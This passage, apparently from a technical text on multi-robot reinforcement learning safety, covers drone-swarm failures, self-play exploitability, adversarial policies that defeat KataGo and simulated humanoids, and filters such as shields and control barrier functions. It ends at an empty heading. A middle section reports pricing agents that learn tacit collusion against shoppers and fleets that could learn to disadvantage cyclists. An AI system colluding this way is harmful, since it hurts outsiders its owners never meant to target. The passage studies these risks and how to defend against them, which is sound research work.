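A swarm can suffer a common-mode failure even without a learned policy. On 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were performing over Cockle Bay in Sydney when some began drifting out of formation. Of the 89 that came down, 83 fell into the water and six landed on a boardwalk, according to Inavate's *Vivid Sydney drone show suspended after technical fault sends drones into harbour* (2026). Nobody reported injuries.

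The operator, Skymagic, blamed a change in the radio environment after take-off. In SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, the company explains that the drones' positions became less accurate, which triggered automatic landings. Drones that reached the geofence, the virtual boundary of the show, shut down their motors and fell. Skymagic also said the interference was not deliberate (DroneXL, 2026).

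This is the operator's account. The ATSB (2026), Australia's transport safety investigator, opened an inquiry that it expected to finish in the last quarter of the year. But the number of losses alone points to a shared cause. If each drone had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, about 10 of 1,000 would fail on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. A loss of 89 would be about 25 standard deviations above that average. Independent failures could explain the loss only if each drone had a much higher chance of failing, and the operator would probably have noticed that in rehearsals.

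Nothing in these accounts indicates that reinforcement learning was involved. Skymagic's description fits drones that follow a programmed route and respond to faults in fixed ways, although it does not detail the control software. The controls are better documented for an earlier accident in Melbourne with another manufacturer's drones. ATSB's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* describes drones that flew through pre-programmed, timed waypoints about 1.5 metres apart. They had no sensors for avoiding each other and relied on accurate positions and timing.

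In that accident, in July 2023, 427 of 500 drones fell into the harbour, all because of wind that reached more than twice their published limit. The ground control computer displayed the wind speed but did not sound an alert, and the pilot did not know about the display.

The Melbourne report also shows that an emergency response can be safe for one drone but dangerous for a swarm. A single drone in trouble could return to its launch point automatically. Sending all 500 back at once would probably have caused many collisions, because none could detect the others. In *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026), Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argue that regulators and companies concentrate on preventing failures and say much less about what an aircraft should do after one. Engineers would have to test a swarm's emergency response with many drones using it at once.

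After the Melbourne accident, the operator began sending individual drones into the show area to measure the wind before launching the rest. The same precaution would suit a swarm with a learned policy, because a scout can reveal a shared hazard while putting only one drone at risk. It works only if the hazard is already present when the scout flies. In Sydney, according to Skymagic, the radio environment was normal in the checks immediately before take-off and changed once the drones were in the air.

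## Training against opponents and the weaknesses it leaves

An opponent who finds a flaw in a policy can trigger it in every encounter, whereas the swarm calculations assumed that flaws are triggered by chance. Game theory provides the standard measures of how well a policy performs against such an opponent.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as when one drone chases another. In a cooperative game, all players benefit from the same result, as when microrobots turn a rod together. Most encounters between robots with different owners are mixed-motive games, in which interests partly conflict. For example, when two robots meet at a doorway, a collision harms both, but each gets a slightly higher reward by going first.

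In symbols, a set of policies π\* is a Nash equilibrium if

Jᵢ(πᵢ\*, π₋ᵢ\*) ≥ Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ\*) for every player i and every alternative πᵢ

The doorway game has three equilibria. In two of them, one robot always goes and the other always waits. In the third, each robot goes with a probability of about 26 percent.

A two-player zero-sum game has a value, the average result that each side can guarantee itself by playing well. The exploitability of a policy is the most that a best-responding opponent can win beyond that value. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, the value is zero. A player who chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Choosing each move a third of the time reduces the exploitability to zero.

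Nobody can compute the best response to a policy in a game as large as Go. Researchers can train an opponent against the policy and measure how often the opponent wins, but this gives only a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, since a better opponent may exist.

### How self-play goes round in circles

Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, then trains against its own latest version. Each update switches it to the best reply, so it moves from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one every time, so training appears to be going well. But after 3,000 updates, the learner is back at rock and as exploitable as when it started.

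In fictitious play, the learner instead plays the best reply to the average of all its past versions. If it starts with rock and switches whenever two moves are equally good, it plays rock once, paper twice, scissors three times, then rock three times, and so on. After six moves, the average is one-sixth rock, one-third paper and one-half scissors, with an exploitability of 1/6. After 300 moves, the exploitability is 1/300.

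Only the average of the stored versions becomes safe. The latest version still plays a single move, and an opponent who knows that move can beat it every time. An engineer who trains against past opponents and then installs the newest network gets the benefit of varied practice but not the safety of the average. To get both, the robot would have to choose at random among the stored versions or use a network trained to imitate that mixture.

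### Why the guarantee stops at two players

With three players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a player the equilibrium payoff, because the other two can change their behaviour together. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays them 1 point each. If all three toss fair coins, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. If two of them then secretly agree to show matching sides, chosen at random each round, the third player differs from them half the time and loses an average of 1 point per round, whatever it does.

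The guarantee also fails in two-player games that are not zero-sum. At the doorway, robot A always goes in one equilibrium and robot B always goes in another, so they collide if both choose "always go". Averaging over past opponents may never converge in such games. The league training that worked in the four-drone races is therefore supported by test results but has no such guarantee.

### Self-play in drone pursuit

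In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025), Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues trained one 40-gram drone to catch another in an arena of 3.6 by 4.8 metres. They compared three ways of choosing opponents over 13 generations of training. The first used only the latest opponent, the second sampled all past opponents equally, and the third combined equal sampling with extra practice against opponents that often beat the current policy.

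Each of the three training methods played as pursuer and as evader against the final policies of the other two, and its score was the lower of its two win rates. Averaged over three training runs, the score was 0.27 for training against only the latest opponent, 0.40 for sampling opponents equally and 0.59 for practising more against difficult opponents.

The pursuer given extra practice caught fewer hovering drones than the one trained with equal sampling, because the program that chose opponents treated hovering, circling and figure-eight targets as a single entry. Once the pursuer could catch the moving targets, the program chose all three less often. Giving hovering its own entry fixed this.

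*AgilePE* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result. Its pursuer tries to keep the evader within 3 metres and inside a 60-degree field of view. An evader trained against only the latest opponent first improved and then got worse against a simple scripted pursuer, which had it in view 9.5 percent of the time at the start, 4 percent after 2,000 updates and 12 percent at the end. Evaders trained against past opponents finished at 5 to 6 percent.

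But with equal amounts of training, the latest-opponent method had the best average in both roles against learned opponents. The reason for the disagreement is unclear, because the two studies differ in their tasks and in whether both drones learn at the same time, and Tang, Chen and colleagues compared only two training runs per method. Both teams tested their policies against existing opponents, but looking for the worst case requires training a new opponent to search for it.

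### Opponents trained to make a policy fail

An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy trained to make a particular victim fail. The victim's policy stays fixed during this training, so the adversary faces an ordinary Markov decision process in which the victim is part of the environment.

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated humanoids that had learned by self-play against past opponents. In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker and cross a line. The adversary won 86 percent of the time as the blocker, compared with 47 percent for a normal blocker, after less than 3 percent as much training as the runner had received. It lay on the ground in contorted positions and never stood up, and the runner fell over without touching it.

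To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's information about the adversary's position with a fixed, typical value. The runner then beat the adversary 99 percent of the time, but it did worse against a normal blocker hidden in the same way. The adversary had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unfamiliar behavior alone does not explain the adversary's wins, because opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 percent of these games.

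If the runner and its usual blocker had reached an equilibrium, no other blocker could have won more often than the usual one. The attack's success varied between environments. In sumo wrestling between humanoids, adversaries beat three victims 88, 62 and 45 percent of the time, but normal opponents beat the last two victims more often than the adversaries did. Adversaries did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots. One possible reason is that the adversary's joint positions make up 15 of the victim's inputs, compared with 24 for humanoids, but four-legged robots may also be harder to topple.

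Training the runner further against the adversary reduced the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner. It won by tripping the runner, at least as often as the first adversary had won before the retraining. This suggests the retraining removed the first weakness but left others.

### Superhuman Go programs

These results could be due to the humanoids' limited skill, so Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Their adversary won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo running at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary won 72 percent of 50 games.

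The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary plays badly enough to lose to amateurs. The ranking is circular, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary defeats KataGo by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game, sometimes until one move before the capture.

A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo 2–1 with cautious, conventional play in July 2026, according to the Chinese news site 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

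KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and retraining KataGo. In the other, they built a new program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. They then trained new adversaries against each program.

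| Defence | Positions the program examines per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack positions added, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions added, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Attack positions added, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

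The rows come from several adversaries, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of games after the nine rounds won only 4 percent when the program examined 4,096 positions per move. But that adversary used less than 5 percent as much computation as the program it beat. Tseng and colleagues found that stopping a known attack takes few resources, but none of the defences stopped new ones. Most of the successful attacks were variants of the original, which human players can easily learn to avoid.

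The transformer result shows that the older network design is not the only cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never be led to explore such positions. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined the two network types in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* and cut an existing adversary's success rate from 70 to 24 percent. This is progress against a known attack, which was already easier to defend against than a new one.

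Evidence from 2026 is weaker because it comes from a remark rather than a test. In August, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can still beat the best programs by playing in a deliberately foolish way, according to the Chinese outlet 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026).

A fixed rule did better than training against one weakness. The first adversary that Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search, by tricking it into ending the game too early. After they added a rule that prevented this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games. They found the ring attack by training a new adversary against KataGo with this rule.

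### Why a high average does not limit the worst case

An average win rate weights each opponent by how often it appears in the test. Suppose a policy always beats 9,999 of 10,000 equally common opponents and always loses to the other one. Its average win rate is 99.99 percent, but its win rate against the remaining opponent is zero. A test of 1,000 random games would miss that opponent about 90 percent of the time, whereas an adversary is trained specifically to find such weaknesses.

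A policy's average failure rate limits how often any one opponent can beat it only if every opponent makes up at least a known share of the test. If that share is p and the average failure rate is f, no opponent can beat the policy more than f/p of the time. Here f and p are both 1 in 10,000, so the limit is 100 percent, and an opponent could win every time. In self-play, most opponents resemble the learner, and p for a very different one may be practically zero.

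### Learned collusion in pricing

In mixed-motive games, learners can also cooperate in ways that harm others. Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price. They earn 10 points each if both choose high and 6 each if both choose low. If only one chooses low, it earns 14 and the other earns 2. In a single round, the low price is better whatever the rival does. But if the sellers meet repeatedly and each would respond to a price cut by switching permanently to low prices, a seller that cuts its price gains 4 points once and loses 4 in every later round. Keeping prices high is then the better choice if the discount factor is above 0.5. Economists call this tacit collusion when the sellers have made no agreement.

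In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that Q-learning programs could learn such behaviour in a simulated market. Each program's only reward was its own profit, and it could communicate only through its prices. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

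One criticism is that the programs learn slowly. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) points out that they needed about a million rounds, which would take 114 years at German petrol stations, where prices change about once an hour. More advanced algorithms in the same paper learned to collude much faster, but only in some runs.

Another criticism is that the high prices may not be collusion. If the programs stop exploring before they discover that undercutting is profitable, prices stay high without any threat of retaliation. A rival can then exploit these programs by charging less and taking their customers. Calvano's group has itself asked in a paper whether algorithmic collusion is "genuine or spurious", and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) re-examines the supposed punishments.

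*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern is consistent with collusion, but margins do not show whether the software used reinforcement learning. The paper also cites research in which prices rise for all sellers when only some adopt faster pricing technology. Competition law generally treats collusion as illegal only if there is an agreement, so it is unclear who would be liable if programs learned to collude by themselves.

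### Competing for roads, airspace and energy

These experiments did not involve robots. Energy is the closest case, because software that bids for electricity or charging slots is effectively setting prices. Tacit collusion requires rivals that meet repeatedly, respond to each other's past behaviour and value future encounters, and these conditions are often missing on roads and in the air. A car that encounters another only once, for example, cannot retaliate later. A frozen policy also cannot learn a new arrangement during use, though it may retain one it learned in training. Collusion would be more plausible between two delivery fleets that share loading bays every day and retrain on their own records.

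Cooperation between rivals can also be good for safety. If the pricing example were about two drone operators, a high price would correspond to leaving a wide gap and a low price to cutting in. The cooperation that raises prices for shoppers would then keep the drones safely apart, and the danger would be that both operators learn to cut in. Cooperation could still harm outsiders. Two vehicle fleets might learn to give way to each other but not to cyclists, because delaying cyclists doesn't reduce either fleet's reward.

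### How far the attacks carry over to physical robots

Exploitability is a poor measure of safety in traffic. If a car always brakes for pedestrians, anyone can hold it up by stepping into the road, but a car that no one could exploit in this way would be more dangerous. Gleave and colleagues chose zero-sum games partly because even the best policy may be exploitable in a collaborative task such as driving. A more useful test is whether another road user can cause a crash that a competent driver would have avoided.

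Attackers also have less control over what a real robot observes. The simulated humanoids received the exact positions of their opponent's joints, but another driver can change a car's camera image only by moving a real vehicle, not by altering individual pixels. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that changing the data directly is easier than attacking physically, so high success rates for data attacks may overstate what someone at the roadside could do.

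Other vehicles can still expose weaknesses. In *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a driving policy collided with simulated traffic that turned left, braked suddenly or cut in. Training against such traffic improved its driving. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a cooperative driving policy performed worse when surrounding cars were trained as adversaries. Human drivers make such manoeuvres without meaning any harm, so the weaknesses matter even if nobody attacks. But collisions are likely to be more common in these tests than on the road, where most drivers avoid crashes because they could be hurt themselves.

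The pursuit experiments provide some physical evidence that an opponent can control part of what a robot observes by leaving its field of view. In ten real flights, Tang, Chen and colleagues' pursuer had the evader in view 64 percent of the time, almost exactly as in simulation. In one flight, the evader dashed towards the edge of the arena, reversed and slipped behind the pursuer. However, the two drones had trained together, so the flights did not test an adversary trained against a frozen pursuer. A motion-capture system also supplied the positions.

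Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' best pursuer caught its target in 27 of 31 flights. It did worst against evaders trained with equal sampling of past opponents, catching them in two of five flights, though five flights are too few to establish a weakness. In two of the other three, the pursuer left the arena.

To train an adversary against a real robot, an attacker would need a copy to practise on. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries for 20 million steps each, which at 50 steps a second would take more than four and a half days of continuous fighting. The attacker would probably need a simulator, and the adversary would then have to work on the real robot despite the sim-to-real gap. But anyone can buy a commercial robot, and the Go expert needed only game records to learn a weakness and exploit it by hand. If a fleet shares one frozen policy, a trick that works on one robot will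 probably work on the others until the next update.

The win rates of 86 and 97 percent are therefore not estimates of the risk to any real robot. But the problem also applies to physical systems trained by self-play, such as Helsing's fighter agent Centaur. Even if Centaur beat skilled pilots, it could still have a weakness that neither they nor its training opponents had tested.

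## Constraints and safety filters for one robot and for many

Retraining KataGo against the ring attack only made that attack harder to carry out, while one fixed rule stopped the earlier trick of ending games too soon. Engineers put similar rules on robots. Some limit how often, on average, a policy may cause harm. Others belong to a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes and replaces any that would lead to an unsafe state.

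### Putting a price on violations

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost C and a limit d to the usual states, actions and rewards. The cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The learner maximises its expected return J(π) while keeping the expected total cost within the limit:

J_C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ C(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d

*A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual solution, which turns the limit into a price λ, called a Lagrange multiplier:

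max over π, min over λ ≥ 0 of [ J(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ) ]

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating λ. The policy update aims to increase reward minus λ times cost. The other update raises λ if the cost was above the limit and lowers λ if the cost was below it.

In the delivery robot example from the section on rewards, the fast policy earns 2 more points per trip than the cautious one, but it collides on 5 percent of trips instead of 0.1 percent. If collisions are limited to 0.2 percent of trips and λ is the penalty per collision, the fast policy scores higher until λ reaches about 41. Suppose λ starts at zero and, after each round, rises by 1 for every percentage point the collision rate is above the limit, or falls at the same rate when it is below. Nine rounds of fast driving raise λ to 43.2. The robot then drives cautiously for 24 rounds while λ slowly falls, until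 the fast policy scores higher again. From then on, the robot alternates between one fast round and 48 cautious ones.

Over that cycle, the robot collides on exactly 0.2 percent of trips, but only by alternating between a policy that is far too dangerous and one that is more cautious than necessary. If training stops while the robot has the dangerous policy, the engineer installs a policy that collides 25 times as often as the limit allows.

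*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that, in theory, the method finds the best policy within the limit if it has unlimited data. In practice, λ reacts late because it adds up past violations, so the policy swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle in neural networks.

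*Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the basic update of λ to the integral term of a PID controller, and describes methods that add the proportional and derivative terms to reduce the swings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) describes a method that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, which reduced the oscillation in simulation. Another remedy is to penalise the square of the violation, but *CSPO* (2026) warns that this can also make λ oscillate, and that engineers often have to tune the penalty for each task.

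Even with a steady λ, the constraint limits only an average, and the discount factor makes later collisions count for less in it. With γ at 0.99, a collision 200 steps into a trip counts as 0.13 of a collision. If all collisions happened that late, a limit of 0.2 percent would permit a true rate of about 1.5 percent.

*Learning When to Act* (2026) compares a penalty weighted by a Lagrange multiplier with a hard override. Its policies choose how long to wait before the next control update, and the override replaces any choice that a built-in check predicts to be unsafe. When the penalty was used instead, with a 1 percent limit on violations, the best policies had violation rates of 8 percent on a pendulum and 35 percent on a quadrotor. By the end of training, the rates were 43 and 59 percent, and the pendulum result varied greatly between training runs.

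### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a safety filter that enforces a formal rule at every step. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write such rules in temporal logic, a language for statements about sequences of events. A rule can be as simple as "the level of a water tank should never fall below 1 liter". It can also involve time, for example by requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds once it opens.

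The shield has to account for an action's later consequences, because an action that breaks no rule now can still lead to a state from which disaster is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) calls this problem fundamental to safety-critical control.

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall across a floor divided into squares. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1, and then it moves that many squares. From speed 3, full braking takes it through 2 more squares, then 1, then none, so speed 3 is safe only with at least 3 free squares ahead. Speed 2 needs only 1. Now suppose the robot has 4 free squares and is moving at speed 2. If it accelerates to 3, it doesn't hit the wall on this step, but it ends up at speed 3 with 1 free square, and a crash is certain. The shield therefore blocks acceleration but allows the robot to stay at speed 2, which leaves 2 free squares.

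A program finds the dangerous states by working backwards. It marks every state that breaks the rule, then keeps marking states from which the robot cannot avoid reaching a marked one, until it finds no more. If the surroundings can also change, the program treats them as an opponent and marks every state from which they could force a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues place the shield either before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it corrects unsafe choices. Either way, the shield works from the first step of training and does not depend on the policy's internal structure.

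However, the shield needs a simplified model that includes everything the real surroundings might do. If the floor is wet and the robot loses speed only every other step, the calculation above is wrong. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers seldom know the relevant dynamics. Their shield uses a range of possible probabilities, which can be estimated from samples, and guarantees a chosen probability of safety for the worst case in that range. For example, if a robot's brakes work in all 1,000 trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence, and such a shield would plan for that rate. When the range is estimated from samples, the guarantee holds only with high confidence.

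### Control barrier functions

Dividing the world into squares works poorly for a drone that moves continuously. A control barrier function, h(x), is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside it. The filter accepts a command u only if

ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h decrease no faster than α times its current value, so h at time t is at least h(0)e^(−αt). If the robot starts in the safe set, this bound is never negative, so the robot stays in the set.

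If a robot that can change its speed instantly drives straight at a wall, and h is its distance from the wall in metres, then ḣ is minus its speed. With α = 1, the condition limits its speed to h metres per second. If the policy commands 2 metres per second, the filter leaves the command unchanged at 3 metres from the wall but reduces it to 0.5 metres per second at half a metre.

When a command has several components, the filter finds the acceptable command closest to the policy's:

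minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + αh(x) ≥ 0

This is usually a quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation that a computer can solve in milliseconds.

Real robots need time to brake, so h has to include speed. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEARN*, give a barrier for two drones that is equivalent to

h = √( 2(a₁ + a₂)·g ) − w

where a₁ and a₂ are the most that each can accelerate, g is the gap beyond the required separation and w is the speed at which they approach each other. It reaches zero when they can only just stop in time.

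| Approach | What it limits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrange multiplier | Average cost over many runs | No model, but training data that include violations |
| Shield | Any action that could lead to a broken rule | A finite model that covers everything the surroundings might do |
| Control barrier function | How fast the robot may approach the edge of the safe set | Equations of motion, a valid h and enough power to brake or steer |

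### Finding the safe set by reachability

The barrier condition is useless if the engineer chooses the wrong h. If h were only the gap, a heavy robot could arrive at the edge of the safe set too fast for any available command to stop it. Reachability analysis computes which states are truly safe. For two robots, it calculates

V(s) = max over both robots' actions of ( min over time of the distance between them )

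For each state, let V be the closest two robots will ever come if both do their best to stay apart. A state is safe if V is at least the required separation r. The remaining states form the backward reachable tube, from which no action can prevent the robots from coming closer than r.

*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) connects reachability and barrier functions by using h = V − r as the barrier function. Reachability then gives the largest possible safe set, and the barrier condition keeps the robots inside it with small corrections.

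The drawback is the amount of computation. Five numbers describe two air taxis relative to each other: two for position, one for heading and one for each vehicle's speed. Choi, Aloor and colleagues computed V for this case within an hour on a graphics card. A third vehicle adds four more numbers. With 50 grid points for each added number, the program would have to compute V at about 6 million times as many states.

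A filter can avoid computing the whole set of safe states by checking whether a backup controller, such as one that brakes hard, could still keep the robot safe after the proposed action. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three methods of this kind. A poor backup makes the filter too cautious, because the filter blocks actions that lead to states a better controller could handle. The recovery controllers used during training have a similar weakness.

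### Two robots head-on

Two robots drive towards each other, each moving at 2 metres per second and able to brake at 2 metres per second squared. Each needs v²/2a = 1 metre to stop, so the gap between them must be at least 2 metres. If the gap is 2.1 metres and both brake at once, they stop 0.1 metres apart. The barrier is √(2 × 4 × 2.1) − 4 ≈ 0.1 and V is 0.1 metres. Both are positive, so both methods correctly classify the state as safe.

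Now suppose each robot reacts a tenth of a second late. Each travels another 0.2 metres before braking, so together they need 2.4 metres to stop, and they collide at about 0.8 metres per second each. The 10-centimetre margin covers a delay of only 25 milliseconds, and other small errors also use up that margin.

| What differs from the model | Gap needed | Result with a gap of 2.1 m |
|---|---|---|
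| Nothing | 2.0 m | Stop 0.1 m apart |
| Both robots react 0.1 s late | 2.4 m | Collision |
| The brakes achieve only 1.8 m/s² | 2.2 m | Collision |
| The sensors overstate the gap by 0.2 m | 2.2 m on the sensor | Collision |
| One robot keeps going and the other has to reverse | 4.0 m | Collision |

The proof is correct in every row. It shows that robots will not collide if they move as the equations describe, but engineers have to establish separately that their robots move this way. They can allow for a known error when calculating the required distance. For example, requiring 2.4 metres makes the filter safe for delays of up to 0.1 seconds. But the robots must then start braking earlier every time, even when the delay is much shorter.

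The last row gives the gap a robot needs when it can't assume that its neighbour will brake. If the neighbour never brakes, it will hit the first robot even after that robot has stopped. The first robot therefore has to brake and then back away until it matches the neighbour's speed, which takes twice the original gap. Choi, Aloor and colleagues define separate filters for the two cases. In the cooperative version, both robots solve the same optimisation and each carries out its half of the solution. The other version assumes that the neighbour takes the worst possible action.

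Sensors also limit what a filter can protect against. Xiao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology*, built a filter that works directly from a laser scanner with 36 beams across the 180 degrees in front of each robot. It predicts where a command will take the robot and checks that a disc around that point is clear. The filter can't detect a robot approaching from behind. The beams are about 5 degrees apart, so at 3 metres a 20-centimetre post could fit between two of them. The filter also checks only one prediction ahead, so it can't guarantee that a safe command will exist at the next check.

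### When every pair is safe and the group is not

A filter that checks robots in pairs can allow a collision even when every pair passes. For example, a stationary robot half a metre long could sit exactly between the same two robots, which are 2.1 metres apart, leaving 0.8 metres on each side. The two moving robots need 2 metres between them to stop, so that pair is safe. The middle robot can avoid either neighbour by backing away while the neighbour brakes, which requires a gap of only 0.5 metres, so those pairs are safe too. But it cannot back away from both at once. If it stays where it is, both neighbours hit it, because each needs 1 metre to stop and has only 0.8.

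Control engineers call a state a leaky corner when the robots are inside every pairwise safe set but outside the safe set for the group. Choi, Aloor and colleagues demonstrate the problem with three simulated air taxis, which come too close even though every pair starts in a safe state and all three try to avoid each other. Finding leaky corners without repeating the reachability analysis for the whole group is still unsolved.

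Layered safety trains the robots to stay out of crowded situations. It uses a calculated conflict range, the distance beyond which a neighbour poses no danger whatever it does. For small drones that must stay 0.5 metres apart, this range is 1 metre. A robot can provably stay safe if at most one neighbour is within the range. Training therefore penalises the policy when two or more neighbours are inside it and approaching, but not for a single neighbour. If several neighbours still get close, another program picks the one with the lowest barrier value, and the safety filter corrects the robot's action for that neighbour only.

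The first half of training runs without the filter. The required separation then grows gradually from zero, because a strict filter at the start would prevent the policy from exploring. This schedule is acceptable in a simulator but would not protect real robots learning from scratch.

In simulation, policies trained with four drones also worked with eight. Over 25 episodes, the drones reached all their goals and never came closer than the required separation. With a standard barrier function or with DG-PPO, a method that learns its barrier from data, drones came too close about 9 percent of the time. DG-PPO had less information, since it was not given the equations of motion.

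The air-taxi simulations were harder because these aircraft turn slowly and cannot stop in mid-air. The table gives the average travel time and the share of recorded data in which vehicles were less than 1,500 feet apart.

| Training | Eight vehicles merging | Sixteen vehicles at a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 676 s, 0.055% | 987 s, 0.058% |
| Filter only | 618 s, 0.042% | 781 s, 0.129% |
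| Filter and crowding penalty | 451 s, 0.021% | 661 s, 0.056% |

The full method was the fastest in both scenarios. At the crossing, it cut travel time by a third, but its rate of close approaches was nearly the same as without safety training. Training with the filter alone more than doubled that rate. Close approaches still occurred under the full method with its filter running.

The team also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 13 seconds with the full method, but took 25 seconds when the filter was used only in flight and not in training, because it kept one drone away from the others and that drone missed its waypoint. This was a single comparison, and a motion-capture system supplied the positions. The proof covers only pairs, and the method works only in two dimensions so far. The conflict-range result also applies to one robot at a time, so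 its neighbours' manoeuvres could still interfere with each other.

### Control on a constraint manifold

*Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of filter, which rewrites each safety limit as an equation. For example, if a robot must stay at least 1 metre from a neighbour and is 1.4 metres away, the required distance plus a spare 0.4 metres equals the actual distance. The controller treats the spare distance as part of the robot's state, and the states that satisfy all the equations form a surface called the constraint manifold.

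The controller removes the part of each command that would take the robot off this surface and keeps the part that moves it along the surface. It also corrects for numerical errors and the movements of obstacles and neighbours. The spare distance can shrink only at a rate that approaches zero as the distance runs out, so it never becomes negative. A higher-level learned policy gives each robot a nearby subgoal every eight steps.

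The controller uses a direct formula instead of solving a quadratic program, which makes training about 14 times faster. The team estimates that a full training run takes 9.4 hours, compared with 137 hours for a barrier-function filter on the same graphics card.

They prove that if every robot starts on its own surface and uses this controller, no robot ever breaks a limit. The proof assumes that time is continuous, that each robot's commands affect only its own movement, and that each robot knows the positions and velocities of all the neighbours in its constraints. It also assumes that the motors can always deliver the required command.

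The theorem also assumes that the robot can satisfy all its active limits independently. A robot on a flat floor has two directions of control, so it can satisfy at most two limits independently, and not even two if they act along the same line. This assumption excludes a robot caught between two others, because one limit pushes it left and the other pushes it right. The theorem therefore assumes that such leaky corners do not occur, whereas layered safety is meant to train the robots to avoid them.

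In simulation, the team separated the effects of the controller from those of the learned policy. The table gives the share of robots that stayed safe for the whole run, and then the share that also reached their goals.

| Task | Simple goal-seeking | With the manifold controller | With the learned policy as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading out over several goals | 32%, 32% | 98%, 49% | 99.8%, 87% |
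| Steering like a bicycle | 61%, 59% | 97%, 55% | 98.6%, 65% |
| Drones in three dimensions | 74%, 40% | 99.6%, 43% | 99.8%, 94% |

The controller provides most of the safety. Without a policy to plan around other robots, many robots stay safe but get stuck. In the bicycle task, adding the controller reduced the share of robots that reached their goals.

Fewer than 2 percent of robots broke a limit, and the team traces these cases to differences between the theorem and the software. The simulator advances in small time steps, each robot considers only its three nearest neighbours or obstacles, its observations contain errors, and sometimes it cannot satisfy all the active limits at once. Small rates also add up in a fleet. If each of 20 robots has a 0.2 percent chance of breaking a limit, the share of runs with a violation will range from 2 percent if robots fail in pairs to 4 percent if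 they fail singly.

The team compared the full system with DGPPO, policies penalized for violations, and a multi-agent version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. These alternatives broke limits early in training and became much less safe as the number of robots increased. The manifold controller stayed close to 100 percent safe with up to 21 robots or obstacles, although it was trained with three robots. The team did not test on physical robots.

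### Training a policy to do without its filter

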